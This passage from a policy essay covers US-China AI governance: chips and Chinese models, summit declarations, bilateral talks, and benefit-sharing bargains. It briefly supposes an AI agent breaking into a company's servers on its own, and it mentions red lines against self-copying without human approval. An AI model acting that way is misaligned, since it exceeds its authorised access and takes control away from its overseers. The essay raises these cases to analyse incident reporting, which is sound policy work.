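Anyone who downloads a model still needs computers to run it. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to a UN scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. A Chinese model used outside China is therefore quite likely to run on American chips.

Bresnick found at least 16 companies headquartered outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model over the internet. American firms such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks serve Chinese models on American hardware, and Nvidia publishes material to help customers do the same. This evidence doesn't show how many people use Chinese models on American chips.

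If a ministry uses DeepSeek through Amazon, the US government could presumably cut off its access by ordering Amazon to stop. An order to all American cloud companies would remove many of the 16 suppliers at once. But the ministry could switch to a provider of the same model in another country with few changes to its software, an option that users of Fable 5 did not have.

American officials exclude Chinese models from the packages in their export programme, but the chips they want to spread around the world can run those models. Bresnick argues that American success in hardware is undermining American aims for models. The November rule on data centres doesn't seem to change this, since it covers computing power supplied to Chinese companies. A cloud firm in São Paulo that hosts a downloaded DeepSeek model for Brazilian customers isn't supplying computing power to DeepSeek.

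The United States still gets some benefit when buyers run Chinese models on American chips. American companies earn money from the chips and the cloud service, and Washington keeps control of the layer that is hardest to replace. Enforcing a ban on Chinese models on exported chips would require knowing what the chips were running, which inspectors can't yet find out reliably. A ban would also give buyers a reason to switch to Chinese chips as soon as China could make enough of them.

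### The argument over sovereignty

In the week of the June summit, Helberg called digital sovereignty, the effort to build homegrown AI infrastructure, "backward and counterproductive" and "synchronized mediocrity", Axios reports. He presumably meant that dozens of governments would each pay for a poorer version of the same thing. The figures on computing power partly support him, because everyone outside the United States and China shares the remaining tenth. If 50 governments each tried to train a leading model with their part of that tenth, they would all fall far short.

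*A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, makes a more cultural version of the case, praising Pax Silica and warning that an "obsession with digital sovereignty" could fragment the internet further. American officials also fear that countries that turn away from American companies will end up dependent on Chinese ones. Emily Weinstein, who used to work at the Commerce Department, told an audience in Washington that cheap Chinese models, together with the infrastructure to run them, could become a "Huawei model on steroids". Countries would then rely on equipment that did not work with American systems.

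Much of this is persuasive against a government that wants to build everything itself, but few governments want that. The Emirati aim of autonomy through trusted partners is closer to what most governments can afford, and the EU joined Pax Silica while still promoting sovereignty. To run essential services without another government's permission, a country needs a model that is good enough and some computers to run it on. It can keep buying the best American service for everything else.

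Even a modest reserve costs money, and it may not work when needed if a ministry never tests it. Small countries would probably do better to share one. But the value of the reserve depends on how likely a cut-off seems, which the United States can influence. Omaar recommended that the United States offer partners binding agreements that guarantee access even when politics change. Omaar also recommended that it stop presenting itself as the ethical choice, since cuts to aid and shifts in foreign policy had used up the goodwill.

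A guarantee of that kind would have been Helberg's best argument, because governments spend less on protecting themselves against things they don't expect. The EU asked for one in June but did not get it.

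## Governance proposals: summit pledges, talks between rivals and offers to share benefits

The EU wanted a guarantee covering chips and models, which the United States could deliver or withhold. Governments also ask each other for restraint, such as testing models before release, reporting accidents or keeping AI out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Restraint is harder to check than a delivery, and sometimes only the government that breaks such a promise knows it has done so.

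### Four summits

The first global AI summit met in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. All 28 governments present, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration promising closer cooperation on AI risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In two more specific side agreements, several AI companies agreed to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and the governments agreed to support a scientific report on AI risks led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

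Governments made further pledges at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* lists an agreement by ten countries and the EU to form a network of safety institutes. In a second agreement, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, pledged to identify the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose severe risks. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish before the following summit their own plans for measuring and responding to severe risks.

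The Paris summit took place in February 2025, three weeks after President Trump took office. Sixty-one countries and blocs signed its declaration, but the United States and Britain refused, according to Yaqi Li's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). Their reasons differed. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while British officials complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security.

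In February 2026, the United States again signed a summit declaration, this time in New Delhi. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations signed, and that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91.

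| Summit text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 governments | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul statement on risk thresholds, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 88 at first, later 91 | Signed | Signed |

The rising number of signatories doesn't show growing agreement, because Britain invited a small group to Bletchley and India a very large one, and a declaration that requires no action is easy to sign. The only declarations that both the United States and China signed were the first, which was very general, and the last.

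Some of the promises produced results. Bengio's group published its first full report in January 2025. British testers were still examining American models in 2026, including the safeguards of Fable 5. The network of institutes survived, though it dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025. But the Paris declaration contained no thresholds. These cases suggest that pledges last longer when a particular office is responsible for carrying them out.

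The sixteen companies had made their promise to the British and South Korean governments, but a small campaign group, the Midas Project, graded the results. It found that most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise by the deadline (The Midas Project, 2025). The standard was strict, since missing one part counted as failure just as doing nothing did, but no company faced a penalty for either.

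### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments with the most advanced AI, have also talked directly. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the White House described a commitment to address the risks of advanced systems, while the Chinese government merely listed AI among several subjects for cooperation. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The official dialogue then lapsed. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for that autumn as the first under President Trump.

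The new round of talks began with the same mismatch between Beijing and Washington. China announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, but Washington did not issue a similar statement at first, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead talked about a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

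When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, and this time they described their agreement in nearly identical terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements. The Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November.

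Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government explained which incidents would count or what each would have to report. This is a serious gap, because without a definition of an incident, a government could stay silent about one without breaking the agreement. Suppose an AI agent at a laboratory in Hangzhou breaks into an American company's servers by itself, and its developers shut it down within an hour. Reporting this would reveal a weakness to China's main rival. But if Chinese officials stay silent and American investigators trace the break-in, Washington may take it for a deliberate attack, the kind of misunderstanding the channel is meant to prevent.

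Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he instead announced an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

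These are three different promises. Using a ship's defence system that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the others. Using a drone that picks its own targets might comply with the third as long as a general had ordered the operation.

The Chinese account was less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published that evening, Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The report does not mention a military agreement, the testing of models or the incident channel. Chinese officials may have summarised the meeting differently. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observed that nine days later neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The presidents are due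 to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Would China keep an agreement?

People who think China would keep an agreement often begin with what its leaders say. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects such statements. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, so it has a reason to present China as a willing partner. In July 2026 Xi called for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control". In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that humans must be able to "press the stop button".

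A government that intended to cheat could easily make the same statements. They are still some evidence of sincerity, though weak, because Chinese officials take direction from Xi's speeches and he has now told them publicly that losing control of AI is a real danger. But he said so in Shanghai, at the conference where China was promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and talk of safety helped that effort.

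China also has an AI safety institute of sorts, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese researchers launched in Paris during the week of the 2025 summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing bodies whose main job is to represent China abroad. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Several of its leaders seem genuinely worried about catastrophe.

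Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA did not test models itself when Singer and colleagues studied it. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, did, but the quality of their tests was sometimes unclear. CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government was also unclear, though the government probably supported it mostly to gain a voice in international discussions. A foreign official can therefore use CnAISDA to reach people who advise China's leaders, but has no reason to think it could stop a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model.

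Contacts between Chinese and Western researchers have lasted longer than official ones. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019, China Focus reports, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. They have also produced a joint glossary of AI terms, last updated in January 2026. In separate meetings, scientists from both sides agreed in 2024 on "red lines" that AI developers should not cross, such as letting a system copy itself without human approval. Private foundations pay for much of this work, so a new president can't easily end it, but the researchers also can't commit their governments to anything. In Washington, the people who attend these meetings seldom brief Congress.

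China's trade promises are a better test, because outsiders can count what it has delivered. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), Bessent said in September that China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials also complained about slow deliveries of rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates and that factories in other countries need. They had an interest in complaining, but the admission about soybeans makes them more believable. If they are right, China keeps some promises and falls behind on others, including rare earths, where delay preserves its bargaining power. An agreement on AI would also need commitments that outsiders can count.

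### Would the United States?

A Chinese official has at least as much reason to doubt the United States. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council. Five months later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which was weak enough to be consistent with that position.

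Washington abandoned policies that other governments had begun to plan around, although none of this broke a binding agreement. The next administration could likewise abandon the present one's promises after January 2029. Trump's assurance to Xi in Shenzhen depended on both men staying in power. He said the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

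The two governments also keep competing while they talk. The Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add safety rules because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Asia Times (2026) reports that, before the summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and predicted that it would tighten its controls further.

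Bessent insists that competition has nothing to do with the military understanding. He may be right about the decision to start a war, which neither president wants to leave to a machine. His claim is less plausible for pre-release testing, because a government that delays its own companies' models for safety gives its rival time to catch up.

### Trading access for commitments

Several proposals offer governments AI technology in return for restraint. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed "Chips for Peace", modelled on Atoms for Peace. Member governments would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI for safety and sharing its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also commit to coordinating measures such as export controls, so that countries outside the group could not undercut the first two commitments.

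Governments without chips would in effect have to accept the rules before they received much. O'Keefe's safeguard is that the United States and its allies, which control the chips and data centres that advanced AI needs, could refuse them to a country that dropped its safety rules. This would not stop the United States from keeping the export controls and ceasing to share the benefits.

A small example shows how much that matters. Suppose access is worth 10 a year to the partner, and following the safety rules costs it 3. The supplier gains 5 a year from the partner's compliance, and sharing costs it 4. Either side can cheat by taking the benefit for one year without paying its cost, after which the deal ends for good. If a government's yearly benefit is *b*, its yearly cost is *c*, and δ is again how much it values next year relative to this one, it keeps its side of the deal when

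(*b* − *c*) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ *b*, or δ ≥ *c* ÷ *b*.

To keep its word, the partner needs a δ of only 0.3, but the supplier needs 0.8. A patient supplier might have a δ of 0.95. A 10 percent chance each year that an election or an unrelated quarrel will end the deal lowers that to 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, so the supplier still keeps its word. A 20 percent chance lowers it to 0.76, and the supplier does better to default.

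The supplier is therefore more likely than the buyer to cheat here, although most verification methods monitor the buyer. The deal becomes more stable if the partner pays part of the cost. If sharing cost the supplier only 2 a year, it would need a δ of 0.4. A programme that suppliers profit from is probably more dependable than one they regard as charity, even if the charity is more generous at first.

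The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to testing such a bargain, though its conditions were security measures and export controls, not AI safety rules. If a second-tier government had started rewriting its laws in January 2025 to earn a larger chip quota, it would have acted first and received nothing extra, because the Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

Each side's options after a breach depend on what the supplier shares. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, distinguishes between sharing resources such as compute, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the money made from AI.

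| What the supplier shares | What the partner keeps if the supplier stops | What the supplier can withhold if the partner breaks its word |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the partner's country | The chips, until they are out of date | New chips, parts and updates |
| Cloud compute or a closed model | Only the work it has already done | All further use, within minutes |
| An open-weight model | The model, permanently | Later versions |
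| Money | Past payments | Later payments |

Local chips protect the partner and cloud access protects the supplier, so as a compromise the supplier could deliver a modest number of chips each year and provide the rest of the computing power through the cloud. Each side would have some protection if the other defaulted. This would also partly address an old objection to Atoms for Peace, that sharing a technology spreads the means to misuse it, as India's use of a Canadian reactor showed.

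The Windfall Clause (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier proposal that doesn't require anyone to give something up first. AI companies would promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous, for example more than 1 percent of the world's economic output. A company gives up little by signing today because it probably won't get that rich, but if it does, the payment would be huge and it would be tempted to default. The promise would therefore be a legally binding contract, which a court could enforce against a company far more easily than against a government. But a company that rich might be able to move abroad or get the law changed.

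These offers may be least effective with China, whose restraint would matter most. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best American chips they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own. He also thought they were many years behind. If he is right on both points, the Chinese government would rather have weaker chips of its own than better ones that the US could stop supplying. It would then be very unlikely to accept limits on its AI in exchange for more American promises to supply chips.

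### Does trust have to come first?

The United States and China were able to reach their 2024 and 2026 agreements without much trust partly because the agreements required little that either government wanted to refuse. No president wants software to start a nuclear war, so each can believe the other's promise about nuclear weapons while doubting most of what the other says. Keeping such an agreement builds little trust, since a hostile government would keep it too.

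Bessent's protocol on non-state actors is harder than it looks, because the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight and criminals can download them as easily as ministries can. If keeping powerful models from criminals meant that Chinese companies had to stop publishing them, China would give up the main attraction of its AI for buyers who fear being cut off. Agreeing to that would be strong evidence of China's good faith, but it would also make American models more attractive abroad, and Beijing would suspect that this was the protocol's real purpose.

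Ng reports that George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested in Shenzhen that the two governments start with something easy, such as farm trade, because early results can build mutual trust. Officials who have settled a dispute over soybeans may well find it easier to deal with each other. But Kydd's theory suggests that keeping a very small promise is weak evidence of how a government will behave when the stakes are much higher, as they are with AI. The history of the talks isn't encouraging either. The modest start in Geneva did not lead to regular meetings, and the two governments needed new leaders' summits to begin again two years later.

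The channel for reporting incidents could be a more useful first step than farm trade or another declaration. If China reported an accident at one of its own laboratories before American agencies discovered it, it would accept some embarrassment that a government intent on concealment would avoid. The United States could do the same. Neither would need much trust in the other beforehand, because a single report reveals little and either government could easily stop reporting if the other did not reciprocate. They would first have to agree on what counts as an incident.
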